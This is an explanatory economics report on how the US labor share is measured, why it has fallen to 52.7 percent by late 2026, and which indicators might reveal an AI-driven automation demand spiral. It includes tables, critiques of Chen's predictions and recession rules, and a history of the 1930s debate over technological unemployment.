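The FRED page *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* defines a sector's labor share as the compensation it pays divided by its output at current prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline figure covers nonfarm business, which excludes households, farms and government (Mullin 2019). It was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the December release of the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

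The share for the whole economy is lower. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and that year may become the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure counts no self-employment income as pay, and its total income includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

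The pay of the self-employed is the hardest part of the labor share to measure. A plumber who owns her business earns a single income, partly for her work and partly as a return on her van and tools. The BLS often assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees, as Jang (2024) explains. If employees average $35 an hour and the plumber earns $100,000 for 2,000 hours, $70,000 counts as labor income and $30,000 as capital income. When business owners' incomes rise faster than wages, this method lowers the measured labor share even if nobody's work has changed.

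Economists disagree about how much the method of estimating self-employment income affects the measured decline in the labor share. Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin attribute a third of the apparent decline to it, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*, and find that the corrected share fell by a little over 4 points between 1948–87 and 2010–12. *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, a BLS article by Giandrea and Sprague (2017), offers evidence against their findings. Roc Armenter puts the effect at between a third and a half, the Monthly Labor Review (2016) reports. But a measure that ignores the self-employed also holds steady until about 2001 and then drops, so the method exaggerates the decline but doesn't account for all of it.

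Tax law causes a related problem. Since a reform in 1986, many American businesses have become "pass-throughs", whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits. A doctor who owns a clinic can take less salary and more profit for the same work. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) estimate in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* that this shift explains one third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017.

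The labor share also depends on whether we subtract depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year, from output. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 60 and depreciation is 15. The labor share is 60 percent of gross output but about 71 percent of what remains after depreciation. If depreciation rises to 20 and workers still receive the same part of the remainder, the gross share falls to 56.5 percent. Data centers have this effect because their servers quickly become obsolete. Firms that replace their equipment spend the money they set aside for it, so a fall in the gross share caused only by depreciation doesn't by itself reduce spending.

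The Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* uses the net measure and finds almost no change, from 68.5 percent in 1948 to 68.8 percent in 2014. Heritage is a conservative advocacy group, but the calculation is legitimate. The paper also shows the net share approaching 75 percent in the late 1990s, so this measure fell by about 6 points after 2000, when the BLS figure was also falling. The Tax Foundation calculates that capital receives at most 31.7 percent of net income today, a figure that counts all self-employment income as capital income.

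The way statisticians count software also affects the measured labor share. Until 1999, American statisticians treated the software firms bought as a cost, like electricity, but they now treat it as investment. Suppose a firm has sales of 100, pays its staff 60 and buys software for 10. Under the old rule its output was 90 and its labor share 67 percent. Under the new rule its output is 100 and its labor share is 60 percent. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) finds that counting software, research and similar products as investment explains the whole decline in the US labor share. This result depends on assigning all the extra income to capital, although some of it probably goes to the people who create those products.

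Housing mainly affects labor share figures for the whole economy. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie 2015) found that the long-run rise in capital's share of net income since 1948 came entirely from housing. The BLS labor share leaves out the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, so housing can't explain most of the decline in that measure.

### From 63.9 percent to 52.7 percent

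For most of the postwar period the US labor share was stable. It peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and was still 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Then it dropped, and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent. S&P Global (2026) puts the average at 61.7 percent in the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020.

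The record low of 54.1 percent that Indeed Hiring Lab reported for the first quarter of 2026 was the BLS's first estimate, which was later revised to 53.7 percent (Quartz, 2026). The table shows the estimates as the BLS published them. Its first figure for 2025 comes from Fortune (2026), its second from Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and its first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026).

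| Quarter | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 53.8% | not shown |
| Q4 2025 | 53.8% | not shown |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Q3 2026 | not shown | 52.7% |

These figures are hard to compare. The 54.1 percent for early 2026 could be a record low only if the BLS had by then raised its estimates for both quarters of 2025. The 0.1-point fall between the last two rows is also misleading. Unit labor costs, the pay per unit of output, fell by about 0.5 percent in the third quarter. Unless businesses cut their prices, the labor share must have fallen at least in proportion, by about 0.3 points. The revised second-quarter figure must therefore be around 53.0 percent or higher.

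The causes of the two latest falls also differ. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein calculates the labor share's growth rate as hourly pay growth minus inflation and productivity growth. The next table applies this formula, using the September release of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for the second quarter and the December release for the third. The results are approximate because the table uses consumer prices instead of the prices of what businesses produce.

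| Annual rate, percent | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Consumer prices | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Output per hour | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Implied change in the labor share | −4.9 | −3.9 |

The labor share fell in the second quarter mainly because prices, which Bernstein says the war had pushed up, rose much faster than pay. It fell in the third quarter because output per hour jumped. Only the third-quarter fall could be a result of automation, and even that is uncertain. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thought the productivity gains up to then predated AI.

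Other rich countries are a useful comparison because they had access to the same machines. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) found that workers' share of corporate income had fallen by about 5 percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s, with declines in most countries. But *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) showed that many countries' corporate figures include housing and the self-employed, while the American ones largely don't. After correction for this, the share fell sharply in the United States but stayed roughly stable in most other large advanced economies. If that is right, technology alone doesn't fully explain the American decline.

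### Rival explanations

Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate that cheaper equipment caused about half of the worldwide fall in the labor share, because companies replaced people with computers and machines. As with AI, cheaper equipment lowers the labor share only if firms switch readily enough from workers to machines. Many other economists estimate that they don't, in which case cheaper equipment would have raised the labor share.

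Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin consider trade the leading explanation for the fall in the U.S. labor share. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), they found that import competition could account for 3.3 points of a 3.9-point fall in the payroll share over 25 years. Companies moved their most labor-intensive work abroad and kept the rest at home. The decline was concentrated in manufacturing and trade, which is consistent with this explanation.

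Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) emphasize the role of dominant companies in the labor share's decline in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. Suppose one retailer pays workers 70 percent of the value of its output and a more efficient rival pays 50 percent. If customers move from the first to the second, the industry's labor share falls even though neither company has automated anything. They find that such shifts between firms contributed more to the decline than falling labor shares within the typical firm. This finding doesn't rule out automation as a cause, since the more efficient firms may have grown because they automated.

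Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, blame the falling labor share on weaker unions and bargaining. They estimate that the extra pay workers earned through bargaining power fell from about 12 percent of corporate output in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s. Bernstein's observation that the labor share has been falling despite low unemployment supports this, because before 2000 workers could usually use a tight labor market to win back some of what they had lost.

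In these estimates, cheaper equipment explains half of the decline in the labor share, imports about 85 percent, the accounting treatment of software all of it, and pass-through businesses a third. Together they add up to more than two and a half times the decline, so they can't all be right as stated. The studies cover different periods and sectors, and most were designed to test one favored cause.

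Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2022) avoid this problem in *The Decline of the Labor Share* by estimating the effects of four causes together: more market power for firms, less for workers, cheaper equipment, and automation. They use a statistical model to distinguish the causes by the combination of changes each should produce in the economy. For example, more market power for firms should raise profits and reduce output, whereas automation should raise both. They find that automation is the main cause of the long-run decline in the United States, and that firms' growing market power contributed significantly after 2000.

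This is the most direct estimate of the automation part, but the model treats anything that produces the same pattern in the data as automation. Moving a call center abroad would raise profits and output while holding wages down, much as replacing it with software would. The estimate is therefore better read as the combined effect of ways to produce with fewer American workers. It also implies that automation lowered the labor share for decades without a demand spiral.

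The industry data fit that reading, though they fit others too. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026), a New York Fed analysis, found that the recent fall happened within industries, as it did after the two previous recessions. Little or none of it came from output moving toward industries that employ few people. In *Latent changes in the labour share*, Goos and van't Klooster (2026) agree about the total but find that it combines large shifts in consumer demand between industries that have so far cancelled out. They conclude that an endless decline is not inevitable, because a stronger move in demand toward industries that need many people could offset some of the effect of AI.

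Some of the share of income that workers have lost has gone to taxes and retained profits rather than to shareholders. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, calculates that wages and salaries rose 68 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while taxes on production and imports rose 87 percent, partly because of tariffs. Dividends and interest paid to individuals rose only 52 percent, and profits that companies kept rose 168 percent. Long finds the growth in retained profits reassuring because companies can reinvest them, but those profits support spending only if companies do reinvest them.

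### The natural interest rate

_The R*–Labor Share Nexus_ (2026), by Sophia Cho and John Williams, offers a different account of the decline by comparing the labor share with the natural interest rate, R*. Between 1970 and 2000, their estimates of the natural rate ranged from 2.5 to 4 percent, and the labor share ranged from 60 to 65 percent. In recent years the natural rate has been about 1 percent and the labor share about 55 percent.

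Two series that both drift downward can look related by chance, but tests give strong evidence that the gap between the natural rate and the labor share stays within bounds over the long run. In the estimated model, a natural rate one point higher goes with a labor share about 2.5 points higher, and the actual share closes half of any gap from its predicted level in about three quarters. A fall in the natural rate from 3 percent to 1 percent would therefore account for about 5 points of the labor share's decline. Adding a time trend, or ending the sample before the 2007 to 2009 recession, changes the estimate only modestly.

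Cho and Williams suggest that slower productivity growth and longer lives could lower both interest rates and the labor share. They don't claim that low rates cause a low labor share. The correlation between the labor share and the natural rate weakens when they use only the part of the natural rate that reflects economic growth, so something besides growth must be involved. Fornaro and Wolf think their model of an AI slump can explain the correlation. In the model, automation lowers the labor share and eventually the natural rate.

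In that model, though, the natural rate first rises during the investment boom and falls along with the labor share only later. A fall in the labor share from 55 to 52.7 percent would normally go with a fall of about one point in the natural rate. If the natural rate has instead been steady or rising, as upward pressure from data center construction would suggest, the old relationship has broken down in the way Fornaro and Wolf describe. This would be weak evidence, because the natural rate is only an estimate and the Cho and Williams equation's estimates of the labor share are typically off by about half a point in a single quarter.

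### How well it works as an early signal

A falling labor share barely helps distinguish a demand spiral from an ordinary adjustment, because machines take over tasks from workers in both. The two differ only later, when the share levels off in an adjustment but keeps falling in a spiral, even if the technology stops improving.

The figures also arrive late. The third quarter of 2026 ended on September 30, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its first estimates on November 5 and revised them on December 8. If firms had begun mass layoffs on October 1, the effect would first appear in the release due on February 4, 2027. Revisions can also be large. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate of productivity growth, 3.6 percent, which the BLS raised to 4.9 percent a month later. Earlier in 2026, the BLS lowered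 its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in a row. A three-point fall in the labor share over two years would average just under 0.4 points a quarter, about the size of the revision for early 2026.

The labor share also moves with the ordinary business cycle. Audoly and colleagues show that before 2000 it typically rose in recessions, fell in the recovery, and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, it fell more steeply than before and never properly recovered. A falling share early in an expansion is therefore normal. Interest rates also affect the share. *The Link Between Monetary Policy and the Labor Share* (Badinger, Glocker and Schiman-Vukan, 2026) shows that a DSGE model can reproduce the share's response to central bank decisions if changing the number of workers is costly for firms.

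The 2000s are a good test because the labor share fell sharply after decades of stability. A ministry that took the fall as the start of a spiral would have been wrong. Output was nearly a fifth higher in 2007 than in 2000, and unemployment averaged 4.6 percent in 2006 and 2007. Heavy household borrowing made the economy less healthy than it looked, but the crash that followed came through housing and banks, and spending eventually recovered even though the labor share did not.

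The speed of the labor share's fall is more informative than its direction. Since early 2000 the share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year on average. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent and productivity 2.4 percent, which implies a fall of about 0.9 points. That is about twice the usual pace, but much slower than in the Citrini Research scenario, where the share falls 10 points in about four years. An energy price shock could also cause one fast year, so a fall that continues when inflation is low and speeds up after sales weaken would be stronger evidence of a spiral.

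If the labor share fell mostly in industries exposed to AI, that would help rule out other causes. In the 2000s, the fall was largest in manufacturing and trade, which pointed to imports. A large fall in software, finance and professional services, with little change in construction or restaurants, would point to AI. But pass-through firms are common in finance and professional services, so changes in tax planning could produce the same pattern.

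Industry figures can also hide part of the change. Suppose an accounting firm has sales of 100, pays 60 in wages and buys nothing from other firms. It then cuts wages by 10 and buys an AI subscription for 8. Statisticians subtract the subscription from the firm's output, which falls to 92, so its labor share falls to 54 percent rather than 50. The other 8 counts as output of the AI company, which may employ very few people for each dollar of sales. Analysts should therefore combine AI suppliers with the industries that use AI. For now, the quarterly release gives separate figures for little more than manufacturing. Unit labor costs there rose 5.2 percent over the year, while they fell 0.8 percent across all nonfinancial corporations. The squeeze on labor's share is thus probably outside manufacturing, but that includes everything from oil wells to hospitals.

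The strongest sign of a spiral would be a labor share that falls quickly while output is weak. In a typical recession before 2000, the share rose at first, and a boom driven by AI investment would lower it while output grew. The only clear warning against relying on this combination is the 2007 to 2009 recession, when the share also dropped sharply, for reasons that had more to do with a banking crisis than with automation. A financial explanation would be less convincing if the fall were also concentrated in industries exposed to AI.

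In the third quarter of 2026, the labor share was falling fast, but firms as a whole were not short of customers. Nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent that quarter and was 2.6 percent higher than a year earlier. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the same year.

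## Which other indicators could give early warning

The labor share falls in both an ordinary adjustment and a demand spiral, so a finance ministry has to look at what changes along with it. The ministry also has to rule out an ordinary recession, which might follow an energy price shock or a rise in interest rates, and an AI investment bust, in which investors lose confidence in AI, share prices fall, and companies stop building data centers.

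### What should happen in each case

The table shows how each indicator should change if only one of the four things is happening. "Exposed" jobs are those in which AI could do much of the work.

| Indicator | Ordinary adjustment | Ordinary recession | AI investment bust | Automation demand spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Rises | Sags, or rises if firms cut staff quickly | Grows more slowly | Rises |
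| Output | Stays near trend, or returns to it | Falls below trend | Falls below trend | Falls further below trend each round |
| Unemployment | Rises somewhat, mostly in exposed jobs | Rises quickly, most in construction and manufacturing | Rises first at technology companies and data center builders | Rises first in exposed jobs, then in shops and restaurants |
| Hiring and layoffs | Exposed jobs shrink, others grow | Hiring falls and layoffs rise almost everywhere | Layoffs start at AI suppliers | Exposed jobs shrink first, and others don't make up for them |
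| Consumption | Dips among displaced workers | Falls most among people with little savings | Falls first among shareholders | Falls first among well-paid workers, then among low-paid ones |
| Investment | Rises in many industries | Falls in most industries | AI investment collapses first | AI investment holds up while the rest falls |
| Inflation | May rise, then ease | Usually falls | Falls, starting with chips and construction | Falls, starting with services that AI provides |
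| Real interest rates | Rise, then fall | Fall | Fall | Fall, perhaps as far as they can go |
| Credit quality of high earners | Slips in a few occupations | Holds up better than that of low earners | Slips among people who relied on their shares | Slips among laid-off office workers, and keeps slipping |
| Automation at firms with falling sales | Little or no faster than elsewhere | Perhaps faster for a while | Could go either way | Fastest where sales fall most |

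No single indicator identifies a spiral. Output per hour rises in both a spiral and an ordinary adjustment to automation because machines take over work that people did. It used to fall in ordinary recessions because firms kept some staff they didn't need, but American firms have become quicker to cut jobs. In 2009, during a banking crisis, US output per hour rose by more than 3 percent while output fell.

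Investment is the best way to tell a spiral from an AI bust. A bust starts with companies cutting their spending on AI. In a spiral, companies buy more AI because their sales are weak, while restaurants and shops stop opening new branches. Total investment might not show this, and it doesn't change in the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe. The ministry would need separate figures for investment in AI and in everything else.

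Inflation helps to tell a spiral from an adjustment in which the central bank keeps people at work. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, prices rise at first in such an adjustment but fall in a slump. In the slump, each worker produces about 7 percent more and workers receive 57 percent of output instead of 60, so real pay per worker rises by about 1.5 percent. If money wages haven't changed, prices must be about 1.5 percent lower. An oil shock or a new tariff could easily hide such a small difference.

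Real interest rates are less useful because they partly reflect what the central bank believes is happening. It would cut rates in a recession, a bust or a spiral. The only distinctive movement is a rise at the start of an adjustment, but any investment boom would also cause that.

Consumption data are more useful if the ministry knows who is cutting back. In a spiral, well-paid office workers would cut back first, perhaps two or three quarters after losing their jobs, followed by the waiters and shop assistants whose wages depended on their spending. But many well-paid workers also own shares, so a market crash could look similar. To distinguish the two, the ministry could compare people with high salaries and few shares, such as young programmers, with retired people who own many shares. If the programmers cut back first, falling share prices are unlikely to be the cause.

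Mortgage defaults could give a late but sudden signal. Chen calculates that a borrower who spends two-thirds of their income on debt payments has a yearly default risk of about 2 percent, which rises to 18 percent after a 20 percent loss of income and to 40 percent after a 30 percent loss. If payments take 36 percent of income, a more typical burden for someone with good credit, the same formula gives a risk below 0.1 percent even after a 30 percent loss, but over 95 percent if income falls by three-quarters, as it does for the product manager in the Citrini Research scenario. The formula ignores savings and the chance to sell the house, so real defaults would come later. High earners' credit could therefore look healthy through a long period of pay cuts and then worsen quickly once people lost their jobs.

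### Whether automation speeds up where sales are weak

The strongest warning would be a combination of rising productivity, output falling below its earlier trend, and automation speeding up most at firms whose sales are weakening. The evidence on automation matters most because productivity also rose and output also fell in 2009. It is also the only direct evidence that weaker demand leads to more automation.

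To see whether falling sales lead firms to automate, economists need data on the sales, payroll and AI spending of the same firms. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey collects some of this by asking a large sample of firms about their revenue, staffing and AI use. Researchers with access to individual answers could check whether firms with falling revenue start using AI sooner than similar firms. But a yes-or-no answer about AI use doesn't show how much payroll a firm automated, if any. Payroll processors have private records of which jobs disappear, and AI suppliers have private records of who pays them, but combining the two would require the companies' cooperation.

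Even complete records would need careful comparison, because a firm may be losing sales to a rival that has already automated. Researchers should therefore look for drops in sales unrelated to AI, such as those after a flood or the closure of a large local employer.

Suppose a flood costs each firm in one area $1 million in annual sales. Over the next year, each of them automates work worth $250,000 in wages, while similar firms elsewhere automate $100,000 worth, so the extra automation is 15 cents per dollar of lost sales. If workers spend 50 cents more of each dollar than owners do, the extra automation adds 0.075 to the loop gain. With an ordinary gain of 0.4, the total is 0.475. A spiral requires a total of at least one, which would take about $1.20 of extra automation per dollar of lost sales, eight times as much. Researchers would also have to follow both groups for several years, in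 case the flooded firms had only automated sooner than they otherwise would have.

### Hiring freezes

According to Chen, AI can reduce workers' income through layoffs, lower pay, or hiring freezes. Chen expects hiring freezes to come first and to be the hardest to detect, because nobody records a job that an employer never created.

Suppose a company has 1,000 support staff and 2 percent of them leave each month. If it stops replacing them, it will have about 785 after a year without laying anyone off. No one files for unemployment benefits, so California's new figures on claims broken down by AI exposure would not show the change. The people who lose out are those the company would have hired, many of them graduates who don't qualify for benefits.

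In January 2026, Claudia Sahm, an economist who devised a well-known recession indicator, similarly worried that policymakers would dismiss very low hiring because there were few layoffs (Pringle 2026, *I just don’t have a good feeling about this*). She thought AI didn't explain the low hiring at the time. Employers may have already hired the people they needed during the tight job market after the pandemic.

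A hiring freeze is an early sign of displacement only if it is much deeper in occupations exposed to automation than in others with similar pay and a similar earlier hiring boom. Even then, it can't show whether spending will recover, because an ordinary adjustment could start the same way.

### Chen's eleven predictions

Chen's March 2026 paper lists eleven predictions and the evidence that would count against each. This makes it easier to check than the Citrini Research scenario, which specifies no such evidence.

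| Prediction | What would count against it | Main weakness as a sign of a spiral |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment rises or wages stagnate in exposed office jobs | Faster wage growth or lower unemployment than in other jobs through 2028 | Both columns can be true at once |
| 2. Software companies that charge per user lose revenue | Existing customers' spending stays above 110 percent of the previous year's, and per-user pricing survives | Pricing can change without job losses |
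| 3. Employers demand higher qualifications for exposed jobs | Requirements fall | Employers are also choosier in ordinary recessions |
| 4. Consumption falls mainly among high earners | The fall is even, or larger among low earners | A share price crash would have the same effect |
| 5. Private loans to software companies go bad | Defaults stay below their usual rate, and private valuations stay close to public ones | Higher interest rates would have the same effect |
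| 6. Money changes hands more slowly while output grows | Its speed is steady or rising while output grows | Central bank policy moves it |
| 7. AI improves faster than new work can appear | Test scores level off, or under 20 percent of companies use AI through 2028 | Test scores can't exceed 100 percent |
| 8. Prices in exposed industries fall too little to make up for lower wages | Prices fall by more than wages | Wage rates don't count people who lost their jobs |
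| 9. New work appears too slowly | AI-related jobs absorb workers as fast as new jobs did in past waves of automation | Chen gives no figure for the past rate |
| 10. Payments move from cards to stablecoins, digital money tied to a currency | Stablecoins stay below 5 percent of card payments, and card fees hold steady through 2028 | It has little to do with jobs or spending |
| 11. Borrowers with excellent credit fall behind on mortgages in technology cities | They do no worse than the national average | It comes late, and an AI bust could cause it |

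Prediction 1 is badly worded. If programmers' pay stagnates while their unemployment rate is 3 percent and everyone else's is 5 percent, the evidence both supports the prediction and counts against it. This outcome is likely, because office workers usually have lower unemployment than other people.

Chen offers early evidence for this prediction from 22 broad groups of occupations. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew 6.5 percentage points less in a fully exposed group than in an unexposed one. But the gap was already 3.9 points between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was widely available. Chen acknowledges that the remaining 2.7 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

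The velocity of money in prediction 6 is output divided by the money supply, which is mainly cash and bank deposits. Chen argues that velocity falls when income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it. In Chen's formula, velocity is proportional to 0.15 plus 0.7 times the labor share. A fall in the labor share from its 1990s average of 61.7 percent to the recent average of 55.5 percent would reduce velocity by about 7 percent, but Chen reports that velocity fell 36 percent between 1997 and 2025. The labor share would have to be about 32 percent to explain all of that decline.

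Central banks have a much larger effect on velocity. When the Federal Reserve bought bonds on a huge scale in 2020, the money supply jumped and velocity dropped. When it raised interest rates in 2022 and 2023, the money supply shrank and velocity rose while output was growing, which would be evidence against a spiral under Chen's condition. The ministry should ignore this indicator.

Prediction 8 is more useful because it tests one of the forces that can make up for lost wages, but it uses the wrong measure. Suppose an industry with sales of 100 and a payroll of 60 lays off half its staff and cuts its prices by 2 percent. The remaining workers' pay doesn't change, so prices have fallen by more than wages, which meets Chen's condition for customers being better off overall. But workers have lost 30 and customers have saved 2. Comparing the fall in the industry's total payroll with its customers'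 savings would fix this. Prediction 9 also tests an offsetting force, and it would be much stronger if Chen had said how fast new work must appear.

Several of the conditions run "through 2028", so nobody can apply them until it is clear whether the crisis happened. More importantly, none of the eleven conditions tests whether firms with falling sales automate faster. All of them, except perhaps the one on loan defaults, could be met during a slow, painful adjustment that was not self-reinforcing.

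### What recession alarms can show

General recession alarms would respond to a spiral sooner than most of these indicators. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. Unemployment figures come out early the next month, and statisticians revise them very little.

The rule caught every US recession between 1960 and 2022 without a false alarm, but it did worse before 1960. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, found that its reading reached about 4 points in 1934 and 0.6 in 1959, though neither year had a recession. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) adds another American false alarm, in 1947. The rule has also done worse abroad. OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) describes a test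 in 32 countries. Even with a separate threshold for each country, 37 percent of the alerts were false and the rule missed 31 percent of recessions. Nearly half of the alerts that did match a recession came after it had begun.

Michaillat and Saez improve the Sahm rule by adding job vacancies. They measure how far unemployment has risen from its recent low and how far the vacancy rate has fallen from its recent high, then take the smaller of the two numbers. Random blips seldom affect both at once, so the threshold can be lower. Under their rule, a recession may have started when the number reaches 0.3 percentage points, and certainly has when it reaches 0.8. For recessions since 1960, the rule detected them an average of 0.8 months after they started, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule.

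The new rule soon gave a false alarm too. In August 2024 its reading was 0.54, 48 percent of the way from 0.3 to 0.8, so Michaillat and Saez put the probability of a recession at 48 percent. With data back to 1929, they had to lower the upper threshold to 0.6, which raised the probability to 80 percent. The committee of economists that dates US recessions never declared one.

In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, Michaillat (2025) later tried 95,832 ways of combining unemployment and vacancies. Only 1,028 could separate all 15 recessions since 1929 from the rest of the period, and none of those used unemployment alone. Michaillat also tested 34 ways of choosing among the successful rules by applying each choice to later events. Choosing the rule with the earliest past warnings gave the worst results, and would have signaled a recession with near certainty for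 almost all of 2023 and 2024. A ministry that chooses indicators for their speed is likely to have the same problem.

These alarms can't identify what is causing a downturn. In 2024, immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, and Fortune (2024) reported Sahm's point that her rule doesn't distinguish this from other causes of higher unemployment. Michaillat and Saez's rule handles this case better, because a larger workforce doesn't by itself reduce vacancies. But automation could set off both rules, because companies that replace staff with software lay people off and advertise fewer jobs, even if output is growing.

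Slow job losses may not set off either rule. If unemployment rises by 0.04 percentage points every month, the Sahm reading never goes above 0.48. Unemployment could therefore climb from 4 to 6.4 percent over five years without a signal. Michaillat and Saez's rule would catch this case if vacancies fell as quickly, but it would miss a rise half as fast. Sahm warned policymakers in January 2026 against relying too heavily on her rule, because the job market wasn't following its usual pattern.

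### Tests for strengthening feedback

Statistical tests could in principle show that the economy was getting closer to a spiral before one started. Suppose a storm briefly cuts spending, and each round of lost spending takes a quarter to cause the next. At a loop gain of 0.5, half of the effect is gone after one quarter. At 0.9, this takes between six and seven quarters. This slowing recovery from small shocks is called critical slowing down. According to *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021), researchers can detect it from rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. In the storm example, autocorrelation from one quarter to the next equals the loop gain. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.9 would also make the variance about four times as large.

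These tests are hard to use because they require so much data. The table shows how many quarters of data economists would need after a change in the gain to have a 50% chance of detecting it.

| Change in loop gain | Quarters of data | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 76 | 19 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 144 | 36 |

These figures use a standard approximation for the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation, √((1 − φ²)/*n*), where φ is the old autocorrelation and *n* the number of observations. They assume that economists would notice a change of two standard errors. Monthly data would barely help, because they divide the same slow recoveries into smaller pieces. Detecting a change in quarterly autocorrelation from 0.8 to 0.9 would still take about 400 months, or 33 years.

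Published examples also give reason to doubt rising variance and autocorrelation as warning signs. In the simulations in *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), autocorrelation rises as a system approaches its tipping point, but it fluctuates so much in a single run that it is hard to interpret, and we can observe only one run of an economy. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) found no upward trend in autocorrelation before the tipping point in a model of cloud cover. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) shows that variance and autocorrelation can even fall before a sudden change.

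False alarms are possible too. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) proves that stable systems can produce all the usual warning signs for a time if their parts affect one another unequally. In a made-up example of how this could happen in an economy, layoffs reduce spending but weak spending causes no layoffs, so there is no feedback. Layoffs start at 1 and shrink by a fifth each quarter. Each quarter's spending shortfall equals the previous quarter's layoffs plus four-fifths of the previous quarter's shortfall.

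| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Spending shortfall | 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 1.97 | 1.84 |

Spending gets worse for a year, even though both parts of the system are recovering at a steady rate. Someone who looked only at spending might mistake this for the start of a spiral.

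Regime-switching models assume that the economy alternates between states such as expansion and recession, and use recent data to estimate which one it is in. To recognize a state, they need past examples of it. The United States has had 15 recessions since 1929 but no automation demand spiral, so a model of this kind would probably label a spiral a recession. The signal might also come late. Michaillat recounts that two such models signaled the recession that began in January 2008 only in January 2009, a month after the official announcement.

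Explosive-root tests look for the spiral itself by checking whether each deviation from normal tends to be larger than the one before. Economists mostly use them to find bubbles in share prices. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, who developed the best-known version, suggest testing periods no shorter than 1 percent of the sample plus 1.8 times the square root of the number of observations. With 25 years of quarterly data, that is 19 quarters.

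A spiral that started small could go unnoticed for even longer. Suppose the shortfall begins at 0.1 percent of spending and grows by 10 percent a quarter, while spending normally varies by about 0.5 percent. The shortfall would take about six years to reach 1 percent, twice the normal variation. If it began at 0.5 percent, it would take less than two years.

An explosive-root test can't separate feedback from an outside cause that is growing. If the spending lost directly to better AI grew 10 percent each quarter, the test would soon estimate a root of 1.1 even at a loop gain of 0.5.

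## How the technological unemployment debates of the 1930s, 1960s and 2010s were settled

The United States has never had a confirmed automation demand spiral, but economists have argued three times in the past century about whether machines or weak spending were causing high unemployment. Well-informed people made the wrong diagnosis each time, and the evidence against it took years to arrive.

### The 1930s

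The worry that machines would take jobs began before the Great Depression. On February 26, 1928, the New York Times ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, think the economist Sumner Slichter probably coined the term "technological unemployment" that month. Slichter pointed to large falls in factory and railroad employment. He believed that business cycles had become easier to control, so unemployment from technical progress would be "with us permanently". In 1929 unemployment was 3.2 percent, and then the Great Depression began.

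Keynes took up the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He wrote that people were finding ways to save labor faster than they were finding new uses for it, but that this was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". In *The General Theory* (1936), he blamed mass unemployment on a lack of spending.

In the winter of 1932–33, about a quarter of the American workforce was unemployed, and the technocracy movement briefly became a craze. Its leader, Howard Scott, worked with a group at Columbia University that was measuring how much energy and labor industry used. He concluded that machines had made wages and prices obsolete. He wanted engineers to run production and give everyone certificates for a share of the energy. Columbia broke with Scott in January 1933, and the press soon lost interest.

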